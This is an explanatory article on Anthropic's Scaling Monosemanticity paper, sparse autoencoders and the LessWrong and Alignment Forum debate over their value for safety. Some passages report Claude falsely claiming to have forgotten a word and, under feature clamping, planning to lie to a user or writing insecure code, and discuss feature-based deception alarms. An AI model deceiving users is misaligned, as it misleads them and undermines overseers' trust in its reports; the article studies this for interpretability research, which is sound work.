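# How the Alignment Forum and LessWrong received Scaling Monosemanticity, and the Golden Gate Claude demonstration

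## What did Anthropic publish in May 2024, and who discussed it?

The AI company Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a research paper by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, on 21 May 2024. The paper is about the internal workings of Claude 3 Sonnet, the medium-sized language model that Anthropic then had in production. Its main result is a catalogue of millions of "features", which are directions in the model's internal activity that each seem to track one recognisable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science or errors in computer code. "Monosemantic" means having a single meaning.

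The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining its internals. Eight months earlier, the same team had extracted features from a tiny one-layer transformer (the type of network behind modern language models), and a major worry was that the method would not work on a model of commercial size. Templeton and colleagues found that it did. Many of the features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the team had used only text to find them. Some concerned deception, power-seeking, flattery of the user or dangerous information. The team cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from these, since a model can represent lying without being disposed to lie.

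Two days later, Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) announced a 24-hour public demonstration in which anyone could talk to a version of the model with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also went up on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. In that version's abstract, Templeton and colleagues concede that "our suite of features is incomplete" and that they lack rigorous ways to check whether the features faithfully capture what the model computes.

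### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The numbers the model computes as it processes text are called its activations. It is often hard to interpret a single neuron by looking at what text makes it respond, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

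The paper relies on two hypotheses to explain this. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, meaning a pattern spread over many numbers. The superposition hypothesis adds that the model represents more concepts than there are numbers in its activations, by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. A thousand-dimensional space has room for only a thousand exactly perpendicular directions, but for a great many more that are nearly perpendicular. This causes some interference between concepts, which stays tolerable as long as few of them are present at the same time.

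A miniature case shows the effect. Suppose a residual stream has just two numbers and the model needs three concepts. It can arrange them like the spokes of a wheel, 120 degrees apart:

- Golden Gate Bridge: (1, 0)
- brain science: (−0.5, 0.87)
- code errors: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number is −0.5 for both brain science and code errors, so it can't be used alone to tell them apart. The second number is positive for one, negative for the other, and zero for the bridge. Each concept has a definite direction, even though neither number has a meaning of its own.

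Superposition is still a hypothesis, and the researchers who use it treat it as one. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), a set of informal research notes, Tom Henighan compared it to the old caloric theory of heat, which was false but which Sadi Carnot used to develop the cycle that underlies the theory of heat engines. Henighan, who also co-wrote the May paper, acknowledged that later work may well disprove superposition but argued that it could be "correct enough" to be useful in the meantime.

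### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts are directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing them beforehand. The team used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a two-layer network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units in a very large set. Each unit, together with its direction, is called a feature, though many forum writers call it a latent.

Write x for the list of activations at one token. The first layer of the SAE, the encoder, has a list of weights wᵢ and a constant bᵢ for each feature i. It multiplies the activations by the weights, adds up the products and adds the constant. An operation known as ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero, so that a feature is either off or active to some positive degree:

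fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The second layer, the decoder, has a direction dᵢ for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's activity, sums the results and adds a constant list b. The outcome is x̂, the rebuilt version of x:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all the weights to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over a large body of text:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

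The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between each activation and its rebuilt value. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with total feature activity. The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to the error. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because otherwise the network could shrink the penalty by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long, without changing the rebuilt activations.

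In this example, an SAE has learned the three directions from the earlier three-spoke wheel, uses them as both encoder weights and decoder directions, and has all its constants set to zero. The table shows how it processes two pieces of text, one about the bridge alone and one that touches equally on the bridge and brain science. The features are listed in the order bridge, brain science, code errors.

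| Text | Activations x | Encoder sums | After ReLU | Rebuilt x̂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge only | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Bridge and brain science | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 |

In the first row, the SAE picks out one feature and rebuilds the activations exactly. In the second, the two concepts interfere, and the SAE recovers both at half their true strength.

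The first row also shows why the penalty is needed. Feature activities of 3, 1 and 1 would rebuild (2, 0) just as exactly, because the three spokes cancel when added together, so the reconstruction error is the same for both answers. With λ at 0.1, the single-feature answer has a total loss of 0.2 and the three-feature answer 0.5, so training moves toward the answer with less total activity. The penalty also pulls every feature a little below its correct strength, a defect researchers call shrinkage. For example, an activity of 1.95 gives a total loss of 0.1975, slightly less than the 0.2 for the correct value of 2.

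Researchers can choose how sparse to make the feature activations. In figures Anthropic published in April for the residual stream of a small four-layer model, raising the sparsity penalty λ from 2 to 10 cut the average number of active features per token from about 82 to about 9, but increased the normalised squared error from 0.10 to 0.25.

### What the team trained

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the model's blocks of neurons and so takes less compute to work with, and the middle layer because they expected abstract concepts to appear there. All three runs used a λ of 5, on activations the team had rescaled to a standard size.

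| SAE | Exact number of features | Dead features | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

A dead feature is one that never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens. Anthropic had reported in its April notes, which describe the same training recipe, that fewer than 1% of features were dead.

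In all three SAEs, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, which in the largest SAE is less than one feature in 100,000. The reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance of the original ones, so up to 35% was missing. An SAE that always returned the average activation would score zero on this measure.

The team used scaling laws measured on other runs to help choose the length of the largest run. The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. With the best split between the two, the loss fell roughly as a power law as the compute budget grew. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no gold-standard measure of a good SAE. They used the loss as a proxy because a low loss tended to go with features that people could interpret.

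### Clamping a feature

Observing when a feature is active shows what it correlates with, but not whether it affects what the model does. To test that, the researchers ran the model up to the middle layer, fixed one feature at a chosen value, and let the remaining layers run on the altered residual stream. This form of steering is called clamping. If the feature would have had the value f and the researchers set it to c, the stream shifts by (c − f) times the feature's direction. The rest of the stream at that layer stays the same, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

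In the toy model, text about the bridge puts the stream at (2, 0). Clamping the brain science feature to 10 adds ten times its direction, which moves the stream to (−3, 8.7). The later layers will process this as overwhelmingly about brains, so a strong clamp can outweigh the text's actual subject.

Changing a feature could have quite specific effects on Claude. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for code errors to a high value, the model reported an error in code that had none. When they clamped it to a strongly negative value, the model ignored a real bug. In an earlier, preliminary experiment that Anthropic described in April, Jack Lindsey switched off or doubled features in a four-layer model and found that this affected its predictions significantly more than expected by chance.

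### The two forums and the posts

LessWrong is a forum and community blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence, founded by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2009. The LessWrong team also built and runs the Alignment Forum, a more technical site. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, it opened under its present name on 29 October 2018 as a place for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Everything posted there also appears automatically on LessWrong, according to the Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, so the two sites largely share the same debates.

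The main posts of the first weeks, all from 2024, were these:

- 21 May: Stephen Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, scored the paper against ten predictions from 5 May and judged that it had fallen short.
- 22 May: Seth Herd (2024), in *Anthropic announces interpretability advances. How much does this advance alignment?*, welcomed the results and doubted that they amount to alignment.
- 22 May: *Cicadas, Anthropic, and the bilateral alignment problem* (2024) located the paper's value in persuading people outside the field.
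- 23 May: Joel Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, went through the paper's plots and called the features "leaky".
- 27 May: Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, rounded up the paper, the demonstration and the reactions to both.
- 3 June: Robert Aizi (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, questioned the labels and checked whether features from the smallest SAE recur in the largest.
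- 29 June: Ryzhenkov and Volkov (2024), in *A “Scaling Monosemanticity” Explainer*, condensed notes that Palisade Research, a safety group, had made for its talks with policymakers.

Casper's post drew much of the general discussion. One commenter left remarks on the paper there for lack of a better place, and LessWrong's moderators featured the post.

Herd worried that an overseer might not be able to tell what an AI intends from a list of its active concepts. An AI doing cancer research has to think about viruses and human death, so an overseer who saw those features active would not know whether it was planning to prevent deaths or cause them. A reader replied that few in the field regard single features as a solution, and that finding them is a first step toward tracing how one feature leads to another.

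*Cicadas* agreed with Herd that abstract features should surprise nobody who follows the research, but argued that the result mattered because it could persuade executives and the general public. They had been hearing that language models are fancy autocomplete, and the evidence against that view came from toy models and had to be qualified with "probably". Now there was a single result about a commercial product. A commenter objected that much simpler and cheaper experiments had already made the case at least as well. The writer agreed that this was true for informed readers, but replied that minds were changing on general technology forums. That evidence is anecdotal, but it is relevant to a claim about persuasion.

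Burget had previously seen a rule of thumb of 20 to 100 active features per token, well below the paper's ceiling of 300. Joseph Bloom replied that nobody knows the right number, and that the true count might be high or many of the weakly active features might contribute little.

Aizi found that the SAE design was almost the same as eight months before, except that the SAEs were wider. Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, but if its residual stream has about 12,000 numbers, as GPT-3's does, then the three SAEs had roughly 83, 333 and 2,833 features per number. Anthropic's earlier paper had mostly used 8 features per number, and Aizi's team 2.

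Aizi also challenged a finding that bears on superposition. Templeton and colleagues had reported that for 82% of the features in a random sample from the 1M SAE, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, and they took this to mean that no neuron matched closely. Aizi simulated unrelated random activity, never got a correlation as high as 0.02, and concluded that 0.3 is remarkably large. But the simulation is a weak baseline, because real features and neurons respond to the same text, and that alone makes them correlate somewhat. A correlation of 0.3 also means that the neuron accounts for only 9% of the variation in the feature. About this much is expected under superposition, since a direction spread over many neurons overlaps a little with each of them. The team's inspection by eye supports the same reading, since for a random set of features, the best-matching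 neuron had almost nothing in common with the feature in meaning.

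## Do the features mean what their labels say, and how much was missed?

Templeton and colleagues labelled features mainly by looking at the text that activated them most strongly. How far a reader can rely on the resulting catalogue depends on three probabilities:

- Specificity is the probability that the concept is present when the feature is active.
- Sensitivity is the probability that the feature is active when the concept is present.
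- Coverage is the probability that the SAE has a feature for a concept at all, given that the concept matters.

Suppose that 1,000 passages in a dataset mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and that a bridge feature is active in 5,000 passages, 500 of which mention the bridge. The feature's specificity is then 10% (500 of 5,000), and its sensitivity is 50% (500 of 1,000).

### Is the concept present when the feature is active?

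The paper tested specificity on four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For each one, Templeton and colleagues drew roughly 1,000 activations and asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, to score how well the text fitted the label, from 0 (the feature was irrelevant to the whole passage) to 3 (it cleanly identified the highlighted text). The strongest activations all fitted their labels well, but weaker ones fitted less well. The bridge feature was weakly active for other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature for mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use.

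The argument on the forums was about how much of a feature's activity is weak. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Aizi estimated by eye from the team's plot that at least 90%, and possibly 99%, of the bridge feature's activations were in the weak range. For a typical activation, Opus had scored the text as irrelevant to the bridge. Aizi also objected that the online feature browser took its examples from equal intervals between zero and the maximum activation, so each band of strong activations, however rare, got as much space as the crowded weakest band.

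Burget thought that labels could be trusted only above an activation level of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. Below that, the features seemed to be active on irrelevant text and unexpectedly weak on relevant text. Joseph Bloom replied that the SAEs might not be at fault, because the information inside the model could be messy. Templeton and colleagues had also allowed for interference between concepts, and suggested that a weak activation might mean the model is less confident that the concept is present.

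Their main defence was that the largest activations have the most impact on behaviour. One of Aizi's co-authors agreed in the comments on his post, and proposed weighting each activation by its strength instead of counting them all equally. This can change the on-topic share a lot. If 90% of activations are off-topic with a strength of 0.05, and 10% are on-topic with a strength of 0.6, the on-topic share is 10% by count but 57% by weight. The co-author also warned that weak activations still have some effect on the model's predictions, so anyone tracing how features combine has to understand them too.

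Whether weak activations matter depends on what the feature is for. Aizi accepted that labels based on strong activations could be good enough for steering, which pushes a feature far above its normal range. But if an overseer uses a code error feature as an alarm, shutting down the AI whenever the feature is active, and most weak activations have nothing to do with errors, most of the alarms will be false. A higher threshold removes false alarms but also misses real errors. In the bridge example, a threshold might cut the 5,000 active passages to 300, of which 270 mention the bridge. Specificity would rise from 10% to 90%, while sensitivity would fall from 50% to 27%.

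Casper had complained in *EIS XIII* that the paper relied on cherry-picked examples, and Mowshowitz wondered how typical the results were. The team chose the four features in the specificity test for their straightforward meanings, so they don't show how the average feature performs. But the paper also reports tests on random samples. Researchers inspected 50 features and 50 neurons by eye and found the neurons significantly less interpretable. Opus wrote explanations for 100 of each and used them to predict activity on new text, which worked significantly better for features. Random features also scored higher than neurons from the previous layer on the specificity test. And as a reader of Mowshowitz's post pointed out, Anthropic's browser shows 1,000 randomly selected features from each SAE. Anyone who rated all 1,000 could estimate the share that make sense to within about three percentage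 points.

These comparisons are better evidence that the SAEs added something than the disputed correlations between features and neurons are. Aizi's co-author noted that 18% of the sampled features had a correlation above 0.3 with at least one neuron, or almost 190,000 features if the sample represents the whole 1M SAE. The commenter expected some overlap, because some neurons have a single meaning and an SAE should find those too.

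Neurons are a weak baseline, though. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. In many settings, common quality measures and automatic explanations did not distinguish these from SAEs trained on real models. This is probably because text itself is full of regularities, so a feature can be easy to explain even if it reflects nothing the model has learned. The problem is serious for features that track particular words, but less so for the bridge feature, which responds to both descriptions in Greek and photographs, because a random network has not learned to connect the two.

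### Is the feature active when the concept is present?

The paper has much less evidence on sensitivity. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had struggled to measure it, because unbiased samples of text about a concept are hard to generate and a feature may represent something narrower than its label. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature every time, although the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article is a very easy test.

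Readers soon found problems in the published examples. Burget doubted that the Rwanda feature was about Rwanda, since it did not seem to fire on the country's name. A commenter on *EIS XIII* found a line about machines programmed to "destroy all technology other than their own" in the lowest activation band of a feature for AI as an existential threat. The commenter admitted to cherry-picking this line, but took it as a sign that an alarm would need a threshold of zero to catch everything relevant; specificity is worst at that threshold.

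In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson described a more systematic test. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rate each one from 0 to 10 for its relevance to each of the four concepts. For snippets rated at least 9 on a concept, they checked whether the corresponding feature was active anywhere in the text. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely to test. For the other three concepts, the paper's features were inactive throughout most of these highly rated snippets. The brain science feature was inactive on a passage about the growth of nerve fibres that Claude had rated 10, and the tourist attractions feature was inactive on a description of Angkor Wat.

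Other features picked up some of the missed instances. One that responds to the history of tourist attractions was active in every snippet that Claude rated 9 or above for that concept, and another tended to fire close to the word "brain" where the brain science feature did not. This suggests that several features together represent a broad topic, so the sensitivity of a single feature understates what the SAE as a whole captures. But Turner and colleagues could not account for all the clear instances of a concept this way.

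Anthropic's August notes described a related problem, in which a "flower" feature might be active for one kind of flower and not another. To measure how often this happens, researchers had Claude write pairs of sentences that differed in a single concept. When a feature was active for only one sentence of a pair, Claude was shown examples of the feature's past activity and had to predict which sentence it was. The team found that newer SAE designs did better than the standard kind on this and other tests, but could not rank the newer designs against each other.

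Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) found in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that many interpretable features have low sensitivity. They used language models to write new text resembling the examples that activate a feature, then checked how reliably the feature responded. Human raters confirmed that the texts the features missed resembled the originals. The method does not use labels, so overly broad labels can't explain the misses. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider in all seven designs tested, which is a problem for the strategy of scaling up to tens of millions of features.

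### Dead features and missing variance

The 34M SAE was 32 times as large as the 1M SAE but had only about 11 times as many live features, because so many of its features were dead. Some of the "dead" features may just be rare. For example, a feature that activates on average once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of never activating in a sample of 10 million, if its activations are independent.

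Later training methods removed most dead features. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (June 2024) used a design called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features for each token and sets the rest to zero. This needs no sparsity penalty, so it avoids shrinkage. An additional loss term trains dead features to help with reconstruction. By Anthropic's 10-million-token definition, the share of dead features fell from 90% to 7%. The standard ReLU SAEs that OpenAI trained for comparison also had few dead features, so ReLU itself does not seem to be the cause. Removing small activations also made random activating examples more consistent in meaning, which addresses part of Aizi's complaint. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), no run had more than 3 dead features out of 16,384 at the recorded checkpoints, though these SAEs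 are about 2,000 times smaller than Anthropic's largest.

The unexplained variance is harder to interpret. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives this formula, in which j runs over the numbers in the list of activations:

explained variance = 1 − Σⱼ Var(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ) / Σⱼ Var(xⱼ)

Numbers that vary a lot dominate the score, whether or not they carry much information. If one number has a variance of 99 and another a variance of 1, an SAE that rebuilds the first perfectly and the second not at all scores 99%. A score of 65% therefore does not mean that the SAE captures 65% of the model's concepts.

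This happens in real models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the variance overall. Most of that variance lies along a single direction, which the SAEs reconstruct almost exactly. Outside that direction, they leave 33% of the variance unexplained. The May paper and its appendices give no similar breakdown for Claude 3 Sonnet. If one direction held half of Claude's variance and the SAE reconstructed it perfectly, an overall error of 35% would mean that the SAE missed 70% of the remaining variance.

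The figure also doesn't show how much the missing part affects the model's output. A direct test is to replace the real activations with the rebuilt ones and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. Templeton and colleagues report no such measurement, even in the appendices. Their steering experiments don't test this, because they kept the unexplained part in place. OpenAI did measure the effect on prediction and found that it differed between SAE designs even at the same sparsity and reconstruction error, so the 65% figure alone isn't enough to work out the effect on Claude.

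Part may be missing because the SAEs have not yet found the rarer features, which Chris Olah compared to dark matter in Anthropic's July notes. The SAE had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knows about individual coffee shops and street intersections, which suggested to Olah that there are at least a hundred times more features to find. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the SAEs' error and found reasons to doubt that undiscovered rare features explain all of it. A simple linear formula could predict about half of the error from the original activations, and the rest might be fundamentally different. Larger SAEs also mostly performed poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones.

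### Which concepts get a feature?

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the 34M SAE. To look for a concept, they gave the model a prompt that mentioned it and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude described those features, and a human rater judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to the concept. This standard was fairly strict, so a feature for mid-20th-century physicists such as Richard Feynman would not have counted as a Feynman feature. They pointed out that the model can know about something without a dedicated feature for it, since "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

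How often a concept appeared in the training data largely determined whether it got its own feature. The team tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and found a rough rule that a concept has an even chance of getting a feature when its frequency is slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the 34M SAE, that is a little less than once per 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live features.

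The team expected that to find more features, they would need training data to grow in proportion to the number of features. Compute depends on the product of the two, so it would grow with the square of the number of features. Going from 12 million live features to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much compute. Burget noted that the paper covered only one layer, and that a full analysis might have to repeat the work a hundred times. Bloom agreed that this was a challenge and compared it to the Human Genome Project, which was too expensive for individual researchers to carry out. Commenters on Aizi's post guessed that a model of this kind might need from 67 million to 500 million features, and at least two of them doubted that scaling up SAEs would be enough to find all the features.

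Another option, which takes less compute, is to choose different training text. Aizi's co-author had trained an SAE only on chess data and got only chess features, and recommended training on plenty of text that contains the concepts one cares about. This matters for safety because dangerous concepts can be important even when they are rare.

### Would another SAE find the same features?

To test whether SAEs find important features consistently, Aizi took the 22 features from the 1M SAE in the paper's appendix of safety-relevant features and looked for counterparts in the 34M SAE. Only 7 seemed to have one. Aizi concluded that whether an SAE finds a crucial feature might depend on the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights for training.

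The tally is weaker evidence than it looks. All seven counterparts come from one appendix that lists only some of the features, so a feature missing from the list may still exist in the SAE. A commenter gave 80% odds that a search of the full 34M SAE would find at least some of the missing ones, and Aizi accepted that the list might not be exhaustive. Some of the matching is also debatable. Aizi found no counterpart for a feature about betrayal and friends turning on each other, although the paper describes a 34M feature for "treacherous turns".

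Later studies compared the features' directions instead of their labels. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, pairs up the features of two SAEs and counts a pair as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 (an angle of less than about 46 degrees). In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart.

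Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. With 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty, the kind that Anthropic used in May 2024, were more consistent than TopK ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives figures for three sizes:

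| Features in the SAE | Matched in an SAE of the same size with another seed | Matched in all larger SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At least about half of the features here recur in larger SAEs, compared with 32% in Aizi's tally. But consistency between seeds drops sharply at the largest size, and Anthropic's smallest SAE was 32 times larger than that.

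Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur across random seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Those that don't recur have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in text. As a group they still reflect something real, because different runs find the same small region of activation space and divide it up differently. The random seed is therefore a smaller worry for concepts that strongly affect what a model does than for concepts that rarely come up.

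## Did the paper show anything useful for safety?

Templeton and colleagues searched their SAEs for features related to ways an AI system could cause harm, and listed 90 of them in an appendix. These include features for security holes in code, scam emails, biological weapons, flattery, seizing power, and biding time while hiding strength. The team mainly searched with prompts, as it did for the London boroughs. To find a feature for unsafe code, it fitted a classifier to examples of secure and vulnerable programs and picked out the features that distinguished them.

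Several of these features changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction. Clamping the unsafe code feature to five times its highest observed value made Claude write a program with a buffer overflow, a common security hole, which it did not do otherwise. Clamping a secrecy feature to the same multiple made it plan, in its scratchpad, to lie to the user.

The closest thing to a safety application was a case study in which the team asked Claude to forget a word. A transformer can't do this on request, but Claude claimed it had. Just before the reply, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the team clamped that feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it cannot forget information. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

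In this case the researchers corrected a falsehood they already knew about, because they had chosen a prompt that reliably produced an untrue reply. They didn't report whether a plain instruction to be truthful would have worked just as well, or how often the conflict feature is active when Claude is honest, which anyone using it as a lie detector would need to know.

Templeton and colleagues stated that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", only that many seem plausibly useful. They also cautioned against inferring intent from the features for destructive AI, consciousness and ghosts that were active when people asked Claude about itself. A feature for harmful AI might be active simply because the model is explaining that it was trained to be harmless.

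### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, 16 days before the paper came out, Stephen Casper predicted that Anthropic's next SAE paper would repeat kinds of demonstrations from earlier research, and doubted that it would show SAEs outperforming existing tools.

| What the paper would do | Probability | Done? |
|---|---|---|
| Have people look at the text that activates features and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes |
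| Turn up or down some features chosen because they look interpretable | 95% | Yes |
| Give a hand-picked example of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data contained | 25% | No |
| Fine-tune the model through the SAE and beat standard methods | 20% | No |
| Show that the model loses unforeseen abilities when its activations pass through the SAE | 20% | No |
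| Use the SAE to flag abnormal inputs without training it to do so | 15% | No |
| Train the model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No |
| Find and fix a new fault that the SAE's training data did not contain | 5% | No |
| Make arbitrary edits to the model, not ones picked to suit the features | 5% | No |

The three predictions that Casper had thought more likely than not came true, and the other seven did not. In *EIS XIII*, Casper nevertheless gave the paper a score of −0.74. Each prediction with probability p added 1 − p to the score if the paper did the thing and subtracted p if it did not. The three successes added 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26, and the seven failures subtracted 1.00. The score therefore equals the paper's 3 successes minus the 3.74 expected from the sum of the ten probabilities.

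This is a small shortfall. If the outcomes are independent, the number of successes has a variance of 1.04, the sum of p(1 − p), and a standard deviation of about 1.02. On the same assumption, Casper's probabilities imply a 33% chance that the paper would do none of the seven unlikely things. The true chance was probably higher, because a team that tries one practical application is more likely to try others, so failures tend to occur together. The score alone is therefore weak evidence that the paper was a disappointment.

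### The missing baseline

Casper's more substantial complaint was that the paper didn't show SAEs doing a practical job better than existing methods. Engineers can already change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, editing its weights or steering it with directions found in other ways. When a commenter asked whether the steering experiments counted as a practical task, Casper accepted them as a proof of concept but objected that the team had chosen edits to suit its features. A fairer test would be to take a list of edits from earlier research and try to make them with an SAE. Another commenter wanted to see whether clamping the sycophancy features changed the model's score on existing sycophancy benchmarks.

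The paper does contain one small comparison with a simpler method. For seven concepts, Templeton and colleagues took one or two texts that contained the concept and one or two that did not, recorded the activations at the last token of each, and subtracted one average from the other:

v = mean(x with the concept) − mean(x without it)

Scaling Monosemanticity then tested steering the model by adding multiples of the vector v to its activations, with the strength adjusted by hand. This worked about as well as the SAE feature for gender bias and agreement. Only the SAE feature worked for secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine.

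But the comparison strongly favored the features, because the team had picked seven cases in which steering with a feature already worked. The simpler method also had very little data. When its vector comes from only a couple of texts, it includes every other difference between them, such as topic or style. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that people usually have more examples than this, and that other methods might then do as well or better.

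Several readers thought Casper was asking for the wrong thing. One argued that it mattered a good deal whether the method worked on larger models, and that independent researchers couldn't test this, though they could run some of the other missing experiments. Mowshowitz called the standard unreasonable. He thought Casper was asking whether the technique beats its rivals, while Anthropic was asking whether it works at all and what it can do. Another commenter pointed out that Casper had only said the paper fell short of expectations, and that a profitable company's share price can fall for the same reason.

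Mowshowitz expected most of the missing achievements to follow within a year. The Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* was stricter. It required five of the missing seven by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market's creator presumed that this had not happened, invited objections, and resolved it as "no". That doesn't quite refute Mowshowitz, because four of the seven would have been a majority but not enough for a "yes".

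Another commenter doubted the larger plan behind the research. Some at Anthropic hoped for enumerative safety, which means listing a model's features thoroughly enough to check that none of them is involved in deception. The commenter thought this probably needed much harder technology and far more precise results to yield more than "a bit or two" of evidence. Two bits of evidence against deception would divide the odds by four, lowering a 50% suspicion to 20%. The missing features, weak activations and poor sensitivity all support the commenter's doubt, because a check could miss deception if the relevant feature is absent from the list or doesn't activate.

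### Safety washing and hype

Casper was also beginning to suspect that "safety washing" explained Anthropic's interpretability research better than practical safety work did. Safety washing means presenting work as a contribution to safety mainly to gain credit with the media, the public or government. Casper cited the lack of peer review, a wave of promotional posts from the company and its staff, and sweeping claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". The paper also left out earlier research on interpretability illusions, in which a unit seems to have a clear meaning that it does not have.

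The *New York Times* ran an article on the day the paper was published. Casper believed Anthropic had orchestrated the article, though he granted that it included useful criticism. Chris Olah told the newspaper that many challenges remained, but that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". Mowshowitz found the coverage reasonably accurate but worried that it made the progress look bigger than it was. He was confident that Anthropic's researchers were trying to make real progress on safety, but thought the company should be more careful about the impression it gave.

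One commenter said they would side more with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress over the next year in evaluating the robustness of its approach. Anthropic published its test of feature sensitivity two months later, and a blind test of SAEs as an auditing tool within ten months. These tests count against the suspicion about motives, but not against the complaint about publicity.

Casper gave two examples of the harm hype could do. One was a viral post declaring that researchers had solved interpretability and that safe superintelligence was certain. The other came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which told the UK Parliament in written evidence that safety advocates often called AI models black boxes, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue".

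Commenters on *EIS XIII* mostly blamed a16z. One pointed out that Anthropic's team had clearly said interpretability was far from solved. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed that a16z had lied to governments and that Anthropic's hype had not misled it. Casper accepted that Olah and colleagues were good at stating what remained to be done, but still thought broad claims in their papers contributed to the misconception. Another reader suggested that researchers could write to guard against misuse of their words, though this might not be worth the effort.

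Both examples predate *Scaling Monosemanticity*, so it cannot have caused them. The viral post appeared in October 2023, in response to Anthropic's earlier paper on a one-layer model. A16z made the same claim about black boxes in a letter to President Biden in November 2023, and in evidence to a House of Lords inquiry that reported in February 2024. At most, the examples are evidence of how people read the earlier paper. John Carmack, who signed the letter, later said that he had not proofread it, and both he and Martin Casado of a16z admitted that the claim was false.

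### Do SAE features make better detectors?

By October 2024, Casper was more hopeful. A forecasting market put the chance that SAEs or similar methods would beat baselines on a practical task within a year at 63%, which he thought was too low. He also made eight new predictions about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, all of which required SAEs to compete with an appropriate alternative. The most likely, at 60%, was that researchers would use SAEs to find and fix a harmful behaviour. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that his team would write a paper about any one of the eight successes, so expecting an average of 1.65 of them in a single paper made little sense. Casper promised not to complain too much if the next paper did one thing really well.

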